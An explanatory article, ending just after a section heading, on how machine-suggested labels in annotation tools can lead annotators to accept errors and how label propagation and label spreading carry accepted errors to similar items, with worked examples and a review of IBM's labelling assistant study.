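# Machine-suggested labels in annotation tools: how they spread across similar items, and whether annotators accept their errors

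## What a suggested label is, and what would show that it misleads

Data annotation means attaching labels to examples, such as a topic to a customer's message, a name to the object in a photograph, or a diagnosis to a passage in a hospital record. Developers use some labelled examples to train machine-learning models and others to test them. An annotator usually works through a long queue of items with a fixed set of labels and written guidelines on when each one applies. Because this work is slow and an existing model can often make a fair guess at the labels, many annotation tools run a model first and show the annotator its output. Pre-annotations are labels that a machine puts on the data before a person sees it. A suggestion is one of these labels, which the annotator can accept, reject or correct.

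Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OneLabeler*, analysed 36 published diagrams of labelling workflows to find the parts they have in common. One of these is "default labeling", which they describe as shifting the annotator's work from creating labels to verifying and correcting them. This shift saves work, but annotators who only have to verify a label may accept an error they would not have made starting from a blank field.

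### Forms of suggestion

Some tools offer a ranked short list of labels. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2021) describes an assistant that sorts 21 possible labels by probability, draws a bar beside each to show the model's confidence, and displays the top five. The annotator has to click "View More" to see the other sixteen.

Other tools fill in the answer in advance. In the image-labelling tool used in *Beyond Active Learning* (Nathan Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2023), the machine's label was already in the answer field. Annotators could accept it with one click on "Next Image", or change it by picking from a drop-down menu or typing. A tool can also present its suggestion as a yes/no question. In *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw a table from a company report and a sentence giving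 the emissions for one year "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct.

Finally, in batch labelling, a tool groups similar items and lets the annotator give the whole group one label in a single action. Some systems also use graph algorithms to spread accepted labels to similar items that nobody has looked at.

These forms probably differ in how easily they let errors through. A short list still makes the annotator choose a label, but the right one can be hidden until they click a button. An annotator accepts a pre-filled answer just by moving to the next item. When labels are approved in a batch, one careless approval mislabels every item that doesn't belong in it.

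### What a suggestion saves

Nathan Beck and colleagues measured the saving. Volunteers labelled about 100 images from each of four collections, with a suggestion on every image that had an even chance of being right. For most volunteers, fixing a wrong suggestion took three to four times as long as verifying a right one. The cost of labelling n items is then

cost = c_v × n_correct + c_a × (n − n_correct)

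where c_v is the cost of verifying a right suggestion, c_a the cost of replacing a wrong one, and n_correct the number of right suggestions. Suppose that 80% of suggestions are right, that verifying costs 1 unit, and that correcting or labelling from scratch costs 3. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units per item, against 3 without suggestions, so the annotation bill falls by more than half.

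The figure for labelling from scratch is an assumption. The tool always displayed a suggestion, so Nathan Beck and colleagues seem not to have timed labelling from a blank field; they treat it as taking as long as a correction. A correction might well take longer, since the annotator must first read and reject the suggestion. If each correction took 3.5 units, the average would still be only 1.5, and suggestions would save time as long as more than one in five were right.

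In practice the gain can be smaller. Nathan Beck and colleagues also tested suggestions with active learning, which selects the items expected to improve the model most, typically those it labels with low confidence. With the same costs of 1 and 3, suggestions made labelling only 1.15 to 1.4 times as efficient, presumably because a model's suggestions are least accurate on such items.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers discarded every image that a volunteer labelled wrongly. Their times therefore cover only successful verification and correction, and do not measure how often volunteers accepted a wrong suggestion. By this measure, the most efficient annotator would be one who approves everything, at 1 unit per item, and leaves a fifth of the labels wrong.

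### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a value they have already seen. In the standard demonstration, reported in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The number was irrelevant to the question, but people who had seen 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who had seen 65 gave a median of 45%.

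Automation bias is reliance on a machine's output in place of one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on computerised decision aids, distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from it. A commission error is following a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or in spite of contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine failed to detect it. In annotation, accepting a wrong label is a commission error, and overlooking a drug name in a medical note because the model did not highlight it is an omission error.

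The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links a related failing, complacency, to having several tasks compete for the operator's attention, and reports that both experts and beginners show it. An annotator usually has only one task, labeling the item on the screen, so the effects found in cockpits may be weaker in annotation.

### Counting the errors that a suggestion causes

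To count accepted errors, researchers need a gold standard, that is, a set of labels which they treat as correct for scoring. Jacob Beck and colleagues define two rates:

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

A high undercorrection rate does not by itself show that suggestions mislead annotators. The items a model mislabels are often blurred, ambiguous or poorly covered by the guidelines, so people mislabel them too. If annotators accept 40% of a machine's wrong labels, but would have chosen the same labels 38% of the time without suggestions, the suggestions raised the rate of these errors by only two percentage points.

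What is missing is the unaided baseline: what comparable annotators do with the same items when they see no suggestion. The test is then a subtraction, made on the items that the machine gets wrong:

effect of the suggestion = rate of choosing the machine's wrong label when it is shown − rate of choosing that same label when it is not shown

In an invented example, a machine labels 900 of 1,000 items correctly and 100 wrongly. Either one person labels all the items both with and without the machine's suggestions, or two comparable people label them all, one with suggestions and one without.

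| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of the 900 the machine gets right | 780 | 870 |
| Right, of the 100 the machine gets wrong | 70 | 55 |
| Machine's wrong label chosen | 10 | 40 |
| Another wrong label chosen on those 100 | 20 | 5 |
| All mistakes | 150 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 92.5% |

The suggestions halve the number of mistakes, so by the usual measure they are a success. But the undercorrection rate is 40% against a baseline of 10%, so the suggestions account for 30 percentage points, or 30 extra items that carry the machine's error. The person gets 15 fewer of the hundred right than without suggestions. On balance, the other 15 of those 30 items would have been wrong anyway, with a different error.

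In the example, suggestions halve the mistakes from 150 to 75, but the number that match the machine's rises from 10 to 40. When a model is trained on the labels, scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but the model can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a rule. Repeated mistakes also weaken a common check on quality, inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people labelling the same items give the same labels. Jacob Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same pre-annotations. Suppose two annotators in the example worked independently and the machine's wrong label were equally tempting on all hundred items. Both would choose it on about one item unaided and about sixteen with suggestions, and all sixteen would count as agreement.

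Skitka found much the same pattern in a real experiment. Eighty students worked through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that required attention, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events but failed to announce six. Students with the aid handled an average of 88.67 events correctly overall, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But they failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with only 0.18 for students without the aid. (Skitka's discussion gives accuracy on these six as 65% and 97%, but 2.44 misses in six is 59% accuracy.) Because both groups faced the same events, the difference is good evidence that the aid caused the omissions.

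Skitka had no such comparison for commission errors. On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, but students without it had no instructions to follow. Labelling allows the comparison, because a person can choose the machine's wrong label without having seen it.

Researchers can get the baseline from a separate group, as Skitka did, or from the same people, by recording their answers before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and found that 20 recorded a first answer. Yet 10 of the 22 used a measure that doesn't take the first answer into account. It counts a case as over-reliance whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong, even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis also describe stricter measures,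 which identify the people who first answered correctly and then switched to the wrong advice.

Even this scheme can miss changes in labelling, because it records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person switches from one wrong label to the machine's wrong label, the scheme records no change. In the invented example, that would hide half of the effect. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may defend the answer they have already given, and the suggestions no longer save time, which was the reason for having them.

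### Sensible reliance or bias

A large difference would show that the suggestions caused errors, but not that the annotator was biased. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that the word "anchoring" is misplaced here. Any influence of a wheel of fortune on an answer about the United Nations is a mistake because the wheel carries no information about the subject, whereas a model's answer does carry information. Someone who follows advice that is right 85% of the time will make some errors as a result, and may still be doing the best that he or she can.

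Collins's main case is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, but its accuracy in the main task of the second experiment was around 60%. Workers with the AI did markedly better than unaided workers when it was right and worse when it was wrong, which the researchers took as evidence of anchoring bias. Every change to the procedure that made people less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and total accuracy hardly changed.

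The objection is a good one, and it shows that the number of accepted suggestions is the wrong measure. In the invented example, 900 suggestions are right. The person accepts 870 of them and rejects the other 30, but also accepts 40 wrong ones. The total accepted is 910, which is close to the ideal 900 even though the person made 70 errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this distinction precise. They compare people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong items, and they measure this against an ideal decision-maker who must follow the machine exactly as often as the people did. When they reanalysed an experiment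 by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law-school admission test, they found that people did over-rely on the AI, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. These people needed help seeing which answers were doubtful, and a general warning to trust the machine less would have helped them little.

Even discrimination loss is a bias only if the person could have done better. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) set the condition that participants must have had enough information to work out the best choice. Researchers should score them against that choice, not the outcome. Taking an umbrella because of a good forecast of rain is not a mistake, even if the day stays dry. Hullman and colleagues judged that only 10 of the 39 studies claiming to have found flawed decisions with AI advice had given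 participants enough information.

To meet this requirement with annotators, an experimenter would have to show them the whole item, give them guidelines that settle which label is right, explain how their work will be scored, and tell them truthfully how often the machine errs. Under those conditions, several findings would be evidence of bias. Annotators might keep accepting suggestions at the same rate after the experimenter makes the suggestions worse and tells them so. Suggestions drawn at random might still pull labels towards them, as the wheel did. Or annotators might accept a wrong label that the item's content plainly rules out, even though they label the same item correctly without a suggestion.

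Skitka's experiment comes close to this last case. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate, so the gauges were clearly the right choice whenever the two conflicted. They also underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy near 82% when it was about 94%. All the students had to steer throughout, and those with the aid steered no better than the others. There is therefore no sign that they used the attention they saved on checking gauges to steer better, which could have justified relying on the aid.

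## How one label spreads to similar items

Many annotation tools extend accepted labels to similar items, a process called label propagation. The labels it starts from are called seed labels, and the tool takes them as given. When an annotator accepts a wrong suggestion, that suggestion becomes a seed label, and the tool may then suggest the same wrong label for similar items.

In its narrower sense, "label propagation" means a family of algorithms that work on a graph, a network of items joined by links. People also use the term loosely for copying a label between near-duplicates, or for a way of clustering items that starts with no human labels.

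### Building the graph

The tool first turns every item into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. For a small image these can be the brightness values of the pixels, and for a document the frequencies of its words. Many newer systems use embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes after training on other data. The tool then links each item to its nearest neighbours, perhaps ten of them, and gives each link a weight. A common choice is

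W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²)

where x_i and x_j are the vectors of items i and j, ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between them, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Two identical items have a link of weight 1. At a distance of 2σ the weight is about 0.14.

Graphs often work better when they link only near neighbours, because large distances are often a poor guide to whether two items share a label. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) gives the example of two handwritten 2s that differ greatly pixel by pixel. A label can still spread from one to the other through a series of other 2s, each much like the next. In Zhu's experiments, graphs with only near links also tended to do better than graphs that linked every pair. Zhu attributes this to links between different classes, which are weak but add up when there are many of them.

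Items are linked by whatever similarity the vectors measure, which may not be the kind that matters for the label. For one newsgroup post about computer monitors, Zhu lists the five nearest neighbours by shared words. Four were on the same subject and mostly quoted the post or were quoted in it. The fifth was about another PC topic and ended with a signature that also appeared in the post. That link did no harm because both posts were about PCs, but a signature would link one writer's posts on any subject.

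A designer who knows the data can choose better links. To recognise ten people in 5,254 webcam images of a university lounge, Zhu linked images taken within two seconds of each other, images from the same half-day with similar clothing colours, and images further apart in time with similar faces. Video tools use the first kind of link to carry a box around a face from one frame to the next.

### Label propagation with fixed seeds

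The basic algorithm comes from Zhu and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning from labeled and unlabeled data with label propagation*. With two classes, each seed gets a score of 1 or 0 according to its class, and the other items can start anywhere. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. Replace every item's score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.
2. Reset the seeds to their original scores.

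The process stops when the scores no longer change. The usual rule then gives class 1 to items that score above 0.5 and class 0 to those below.

Zhu shows that the result doesn't depend on the starting scores, and that a computer can find it in one calculation:

f_U = (I − P_UU)⁻¹ P_UL Y_L

Here f_U holds the final scores of the unlabelled items and Y_L holds the seed labels. P contains the link weights, scaled so that each item's weights add up to 1. P_UU is the part of P for links among unlabelled items, P_UL is the part for links from unlabelled items to seeds, and I is the identity matrix. The formula works only if every separate piece of the graph contains at least one seed, because no label can reach a piece without one.

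An unlabelled item's score is also the probability that a random walk starting there reaches a class 1 seed before a class 0 seed. At each step, the walk moves to a random neighbour and is more likely to follow a heavier link.

### An accepted error becomes a seed

Suppose six items, A to F, form a chain with links of equal weight. The annotator has correctly labelled A as class 1 and F as class 0. The true class is 1 for B and 0 for C, D and E.

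The four unlabelled items start at 0. In the first round, B rises to 0.5, the average of A's 1 and C's 0. In the second round, C rises to 0.25. The scores eventually settle at 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, where each is the average of its two neighbours. The tool therefore suggests class 1 for B and C and class 0 for D and E, and only the suggestion for C is wrong.

| Item | True class | Score before C is checked | If the annotator accepts class 1 for C | If the annotator rejects it |
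|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (seed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 | 1 (now a seed) | 0 (now a seed) |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| F (seed) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the annotator accepts the suggestion for C, D is one step from a class 1 seed and two steps from a class 0 seed. D's score rises from 0.4 to 0.67, which changes its suggested label from right to wrong. If the annotator accepts that label too, E's score becomes 0.5, a tie. Rejecting the suggestion for D would prevent the tie, but C would keep its wrong label because the algorithm never changes a seed.

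If the annotator rejects the suggestion for C, the scores for D and E correctly fall to 0. But B now lies between a seed of each class, so its score becomes a tie at 0.5, and the tool loses a correct suggestion for B because of a correct answer about C. This loss is small, since the annotator has to look at B anyway.

Zhu describes a similar loop in self-training, in which a model labels new items, adds its most confident predictions to its training data and trains again, so a mistake can reinforce itself. In an annotation tool, the loop continues only if the annotator accepts the error.

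The loop also makes accepted errors harder to count. The undercorrection rate divides by the number of wrong suggestions, which in the chain depends on the annotator's earlier answers. Someone who accepts C and rejects D has a rate of one in two. The rate counts D as a success, although the suggestion there was wrong only because of the mistake on C. To capture the whole effect, researchers would have to compare finished sets of labels with the unaided baseline, because a comparison that takes each suggestion as given leaves out the effect of earlier acceptances on later suggestions.

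### Label spreading, and what it does to a wrong seed

Zhu notes that keeping the seeds' labels fixed makes sense only if those labels are correct. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, likewise recommend letting the algorithm relabel the seeds when some may be wrong. They add that relabeling can help even when the labels are correct, for example when a seed lies among many items of another class.

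Label spreading allows it. The algorithm comes from Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, and its update is

F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y

The symbols are as follows:

- Y is a table with a row for each item and a column for each class. A seed has a 1 in the column of its label, and everything else is 0.
- F(t) is a table of the same shape that holds the scores after t rounds.
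- S holds the link weights, adjusted so that items with many strong links don't dominate. Its entries are S_ij = W_ij / √(D_ii D_jj), where D_ii is the total weight of item i's links. An item has no link to itself.
- α is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much of an item's new score comes from its neighbours, with the remaining 1 − α coming from its starting label.

Each item ends up with the class in which it scores highest. The scores settle at

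F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y

The inverse equals the sum I + αS + α²S² + …, in which each term covers paths one link longer than the last. A label's influence along a path of k links is therefore weighted by α^k. This weight is close to zero after a few links when α is 0.2, but is still 95% after five links when α is 0.99.

People use very different values of α in practice. Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.99. On 3,874 handwritten digits, their method made fewer errors than a version of the fixed-seed algorithm, though the seeds in that test were all correct. On an artificial problem, it also corrected the mistakes in starting labels that came from another classifier. The widely used Python library scikit-learn sets α to 0.2 by default, according to its *LabelSpreading* page, and its guide, *Semi-supervised learning*, explains that this keeps 80% of the original label. If all items have the same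 total link weight, neighbours can override a seed only when α is above 0.5, so they never can at this default.

The chain shows how the choice affects a wrong seed. Suppose again that the annotator has accepted class 1 for C, but now goes on to label D and E correctly as class 0. In both cases, the correct result is that only A and B belong to class 1.

| Algorithm | Items in class 1 after C is accepted | Items in class 1 after D and E are also labelled |
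|---|---|---|
| Label propagation, fixed seeds | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Label spreading, α = 0.2 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Label spreading, α = 0.9 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| Label spreading, α = 0.99 | all six | none |

At 0.2 the wrong seed behaves much as if it were fixed. At 0.9 it does more damage at first, because its influence reaches as far as E, but once D and E have correct labels, they narrowly outweigh C's wrong label and move C back to class 0. At 0.99 every seed has almost full influence over such a short chain, so the algorithm assigns every item to the class with more seeds, overturning correct labels along with the wrong one. This value is less extreme in a collection of thousands of items, where most seeds are many links apart. A high α therefore helps only when there are enough correct labels near the error, which may not be the case early in a session.

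IBM's labelling assistant for customer messages uses label spreading to suggest labels. Researchers are still trying to make the algorithm faster, as in *Algebraic Multigrid Acceleration for Efficient Label Spreading* (2026).

### When the neighbours share the error

Averaging can remove a surprising number of errors if they're scattered. *Resurrecting Label Propagation for Graphs with Heterophily and Label Noise* (2023) analyses a single round of averaging when every item already has a label that may be wrong. For an item that truly belongs to class 0, the expected score is

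(1 − α)e + α[pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)]

where e is the chance that any given label is wrong and p is the chance that a neighbour belongs to the same class. The bracket is the chance that a neighbour has the label 1. This happens if the neighbour belongs to class 0 and has a wrong label, or belongs to class 1 and has a right one.

Suppose e = 0.2 and p = 0.9. The bracket is then 0.26, so a single neighbour's label is slightly less reliable than the item's own. If the item has nine neighbours with independent errors, most of their labels will be wrong for it only about 6% of the time. With α at 0.99, the item takes the majority label, and the error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. With α at 0.2, the item always keeps its own label, and the rate stays at 20%.

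The benefit of averaging neighbours' labels depends heavily on their errors being independent, and the errors in accepted suggestions probably aren't. A model that mislabels one item tends to mislabel similar items in the same way. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020) assumes that an error at one item makes a similar error at its neighbours more likely. In the extreme case where all nine neighbours carry the same label, they mislead 26% of the time, and averaging makes the result worse. So label spreading is good at repairing an annotator's occasional slips, but much worse at repairing a wrong suggestion that the annotator has accepted for a whole group of similar items.

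The same paper uses this pattern to correct a model's predictions. Its method compares the predictions with the known labels, spreads the differences over the graph, and adds them to the predictions for other items. An annotation tool could use rejections in the same way, so that rejecting one suggestion changes the suggestions for similar items before the annotator reaches them.

Correct seeds can also cause errors. *Local Graph Clustering with Noisy Labels* (2023) found that in *Cora*, a standard test graph, extra seeds could make more labels leak outside the target class and lower accuracy. *Graph transduction via alternating minimization* (Wang, Jebara and Chang, 2008) reports that accuracy drops when some labels are weak, when one class has many more labels than another, or when the labelled items are not a random selection. The last condition is probably common in annotation tools,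 because they often choose which items people see first.

### Automatic spreading and spreading by hand

A tool can limit the spread of errors by propagating only high-confidence labels. In *Learn to Propagate Reliably on Noisy Affinity Graphs*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) used confidence to identify outliers and decide where labels should spread next. This improved the accuracy of the propagated labels, especially on very noisy graphs.

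Benato, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Automatic Data Annotation guided by Feature Space Projection*, give the uncertain items to a person. Their tool compresses each image into a vector and then draws all the images as points on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together. Labels spread from a few seeds along the cheapest paths through a graph. The tool's confidence in a label is

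c = 1 − k_A / (k_A + k_B)

where k_A is the cost of the path from the winning seed and k_B is the cost of the best path from a seed of another class. Confidence is 0.5 when the two are equally close and approaches 1 when the rival is far away. The user sets a threshold with a slider. Labels above it spread automatically. Items below it appear as black points, and the user can hover over a point to see its image, select a group of points, and click to give them all one label.

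Benato and colleagues tested the tool on handwritten digits and on microscope images of human intestinal parasites. Some of the parasite collections also included "impurities", bits of faecal matter that can look very similar to parasites. For each collection, they trained a classifier on the resulting labels and tested it on unseen images. The last three columns give the classifier's agreement with the gold standard as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

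| Images | Automatic labels that were right | κ, seeds only | κ, all labels spread automatically | κ, a person spreads the uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 80% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Parasite eggs | 98% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Parasite cysts | 84% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Larvae, with impurities | 92% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Eggs, with impurities | 73% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Cysts, with impurities | 61% | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

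In four of the six collections, spreading labels automatically to every item made this classifier worse than training it on the seeds alone. The clearest case was the hardest collection, where a classifier trained on 334 correct labels reached 0.63, and adding 6,363 propagated labels, 39% of them wrong, lowered that to 0.43. A second kind of classifier got worse in only two collections.

Human help improved the result in every collection. For parasite eggs without impurities, the user had to spread labels to only 154 images, compared with 1,171 when working entirely by hand. But one user did all the manual labelling and could skip difficult images. In the hardest collection, about 2,400 of the 6,363 unlabelled images never got a label, so part of the gain may come from leaving out doubtful images.

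The experiment can't show whether people accept wrong propagated labels, because nobody checked the confident labels one by one and the black points had no machine label to accept. The map could still mislead people, since reducing the vectors to two dimensions puts some dissimilar images side by side. Benato and colleagues did not measure the effect of these distortions.

More recent tools also let people label by group. In *OW-CLIP* (2025), a tool for training object detectors, the user draws a loop around a cluster of points on a similar map, inspects the images inside it, and names their class. One design requirement for *ArtAnno* (2026), a tool for annotating artworks, was to group images with similar appearance and meaning and recommend shared labels for them.

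### Keeping predicted labels apart from confirmed ones

A tool can also prevent unchecked predictions from becoming seeds. Andriluka, Pellegrini and colleagues (2020) did this in Magic Paint, a tool for labelling every pixel of an image (*Efficient Full Image Interactive Segmentation by Leveraging Within-image Appearance Similarity*). The annotator paints a stroke on an object, such as a giraffe, and the tool extends the label to pixels whose embeddings are similar to those of the painted pixels. It then smooths the result so that the labels follow visible edges.

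Magic Paint keeps two layers of labels. The reference layer holds what the annotator has painted or confirmed, and the tool can't alter it. The predicted layer holds the tool's predictions, which it recalculates after every action using only the reference layer. In one example, the tool wrongly extends the label "giraffe" onto a tree. The error doesn't spread any further because it is only a prediction, and when the annotator fills that area with the right label, the tool uses the correction to find more of the tree.

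An annotator can add a prediction to the reference layer in two ways. The first is to fill a predicted region, which confirms or changes its label. The second is to paint in a special mode that labels blank pixels and confirms any existing labels under the stroke. Painting is convenient along the border between two objects, but an annotator concentrating on the ground may accidentally confirm a wrong prediction at the edge of the giraffe, and that prediction then becomes a seed.

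Professional annotators took 598 seconds to label an image by drawing polygons, 341 seconds with the improved painting tools, and 280 seconds when Magic Paint also propagated labels. Accuracy did not fall. Andriluka and colleagues showed the annotators the correct labelling so that the times would reflect the tool and not the difficulty of recognising objects. Because the annotators could see the correct labels, they had little reason to rely on a wrong prediction, so the unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that they would reject one in ordinary work.

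*HEPHA* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a similar separation but spreads labels by rules instead of a graph. The tool uses a handful of hand-labelled images to infer rules such as "a conference room contains at least one table and no cabinet", then applies them to the rest. A gallery marks each image as labelled automatically, labelled manually or unlabelled. If a label is wrong, the user can correct the image or edit the rule, which also fixes every other image that the rule got wrong for the same reason. In a study with 16 participants, average accuracy was between 87% and 91%, though editing rules added about six minutes compared with a version without rule editing.

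Separation stops errors that nobody has looked at, but not errors that the annotator has looked at and accepted, because Magic Paint treats a confirmed prediction the same as a label painted by hand. A tool could record which labels began as suggestions, and not copy them to other items until a second person has labelled the original item without seeing the first answer. This would use up some of the time the suggestions save, but only for labels the tool is about to copy.

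## Sorting customer messages with IBM's labelling assistant

A company that builds a customer-service chatbot needs examples of what customers write, each labelled with what the customer wants. IBM's labelling assistant uses label spreading to suggest five likely labels to annotators for each message. Desmond and colleagues tested it with 54 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

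### The experiment

The messages were short enquiries to a telephone company. For example, "Why does my call drop every time I drive to work?" belongs under "Network Complaints", one of 21 possible labels. Some labels are similar, such as "Change Price Plan" and "Price Plan Inquiry". People experienced in designing customer-service chatbots had labelled 420 messages, and their labels served as the gold standard.

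The researchers set aside 21 messages for practice and 79 for the test, and drew the seeds from the remaining 320. They built a weak version of the assistant with 21 seeds, one typical message from each category, and a strong version with another 200. They added these 200 ten at a time, choosing messages for which the model scored its top two labels almost equally. On the test messages, the weak assistant's top label was right 44% of the time and the strong assistant's 59%.

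Nineteen people worked unaided, with all 21 labels listed alphabetically. Eighteen had the weak assistant and 17 had the strong one. Everyone first practised on the same 21 messages and was shown the right answer after each, but got no feedback during the test. They earned $4.25 plus two cents for each test message they labelled correctly. Those with an assistant also had it during practice, so they had a chance to judge it. But the practice messages were the most typical of their categories, so the assistant probably did better on them than on the test messages.

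All three groups labelled the same 79 messages, which makes their overall accuracy easy to compare. The researchers had calculated every suggestion in advance, so accepting a wrong label did not make it a seed or affect later suggestions. The experiment therefore tests whether people accept errors, but not whether accepted errors produce new ones.

### Accuracy and speed

| | Unaided | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
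|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's first choice right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label among its top five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Participants' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per message | 9.36 s | 8.81 s | 9.07 s |
| Messages on which people opened the full list | – | 29% | 17% |
| Average time, full list not opened | – | 6.45 s | 7.21 s |
| Average time, full list opened | – | 14.65 s | 18.38 s |

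The average participant labelled about 57 of the 79 messages correctly without help and about 62 with either assistant. Only the weak assistant's gain was statistically significant, but the two gains were almost the same size and the groups were small, so this is little reason to think the strong assistant helped less. Individual scores varied about half as much in the assisted groups, which may mean that the weakest labellers gained most.

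The weak assistant helped even though its first choice was right only 44% of the time, while unaided people were right 72% of the time. Most of the benefit may have come from the short list, which cut 21 options to five and usually kept the right one. The experiment can't confirm this, because the assisted screen also ranked those five labels and showed the confidence bars. A fourth group with five unranked labels would have helped to separate these effects.

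With the 200 extra seeds, the assistant's first choice was right on about 12 more messages, but people were no more accurate. This is encouraging for a team starting a new project, because one good example per category was enough to make suggestions useful. But Desmond and colleagues warn that the examples must be representative, or errors may build up as the assistant learns from its users' labels.

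The assistants saved little time over the whole test, about 43 seconds with the weak one and 23 with the strong one. People were quick when they chose from the top five, but lost much of that gain whenever they clicked "View More" to open the full list. On these figures, the weak assistant would save no time if people opened the list on more than about 35% of messages, and the strong one would save none above about 19%. The actual rates were not much lower, at 29% and 17%.

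People presumably opened the full list on messages that were hard to label, which explains part of the extra time. The list was also awkward to use because it ranked all 21 labels by probability. Labels therefore changed position from one message to the next, whereas unaided participants could learn where each one was. Only 49% of those who opened the full list found it easy to locate the label they wanted, and one used the browser's search function instead. Desmond and colleagues suggest showing the top five labels next to a full alphabetical list.

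A list that is slow to open may also encourage errors. When the right label isn't in the top five, an annotator who leaves the list closed is certain to choose a wrong one. Messages took 8 to 11 seconds longer when the list was open. At $4.25 for a task meant to last half an hour, a worker earns two cents, the value of a right answer, in about 8.5 seconds. Opening the list took roughly that long, so a worker who wanted to earn money efficiently had reason to settle for a plausible label in the top five.

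Participants opened the list more often than they needed to. With the weak assistant, the right label was missing from the top five on about 11 messages, but people opened the list on about 23. With the strong one, the figures were about 5 and 13. This suggests that they didn't simply accept the tool's suggestions. When they opened the list, they labelled only 66% of messages correctly with the weak assistant and 60% with the strong one, compared with 83% and 81% when they didn't open it, though the difference may come from the messages rather than the list.

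### Did people rely on it too much?

Desmond and colleagues conclude that participants did not over-rely on the assistant. Participants chose its first suggestion on 45% of messages with the weak assistant and 64% with the strong one, which the researchers take as a sign that people adjusted to its quality. These rates are close to the shares of suggestions that were right (44% and 59%), but they don't show which suggestions people accepted.

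The undercorrection rates are more informative. When the assistant's first choice was wrong, people still chose it 11% of the time with the weak assistant and 26% of the time with the strong one. Combined with the other averages, these rates show roughly what a typical participant did.

| Of 79 messages | Weak assistant | Strong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion right, accepted | 31 | 42 |
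| First suggestion right, rejected | 4 | 5 |
| First suggestion wrong, accepted | 5 | 8 |
| First suggestion wrong, right label chosen instead | 32 | 20 |
| First suggestion wrong, another wrong label chosen | 7 | 4 |

The participants were clearly checking the suggestions. Someone who accepted every first suggestion would have labelled 35 or 47 messages correctly, depending on the assistant, but the average participant labelled about 62 correctly with either one. Overcorrection rates were low, at about 12% and 10%.

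The table also shows the share of mistakes accounted for by the assistant's first choice, which can't be seen in the accuracy scores. Both assisted groups made about 17 mistakes, but this share was about three in ten in the weak group and nearly half in the strong group. Two annotators using the strong assistant would therefore be more likely to make the same mistake.

These results do not establish that the suggestions caused the errors, because Desmond and colleagues do not report how often unaided participants chose the same wrong labels for these messages. Unaided participants averaged about 22 mistakes each. If almost none of those matched the strong assistant's wrong labels, the suggestions caused nearly all of the 8 errors that its users accepted. If about 8 matched, the suggestions may have caused none.

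The missing figure would be easy to calculate, because the researchers stored every answer and all three groups saw the same messages. For each message that an assistant got wrong, they could count how many of the 19 unaided participants picked the same wrong label. With only 19 people, the result for a single message would be rough, but an average over 32 or 44 messages would be much more reliable.

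The same gap makes it hard to compare the two assistants. The weak one was wrong on about 44 messages and the strong one on about 32. With 200 more seeds, the strong assistant had probably stopped making most of the obvious mistakes, such as filing a complaint about dropped calls under "Swap Device". Its remaining mistakes may have been close calls that people also get wrong without an assistant, such as whether a customer is asking about a price plan or wants to change it. Suppose that unaided people would have chosen the weak assistant's wrong labels 9% of the time and the strong one's 24% of the time. Each assistant would then have added only two percentage points, and we could learn almost nothing about trust from the difference between 11% and 26%.

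### The confidence bars

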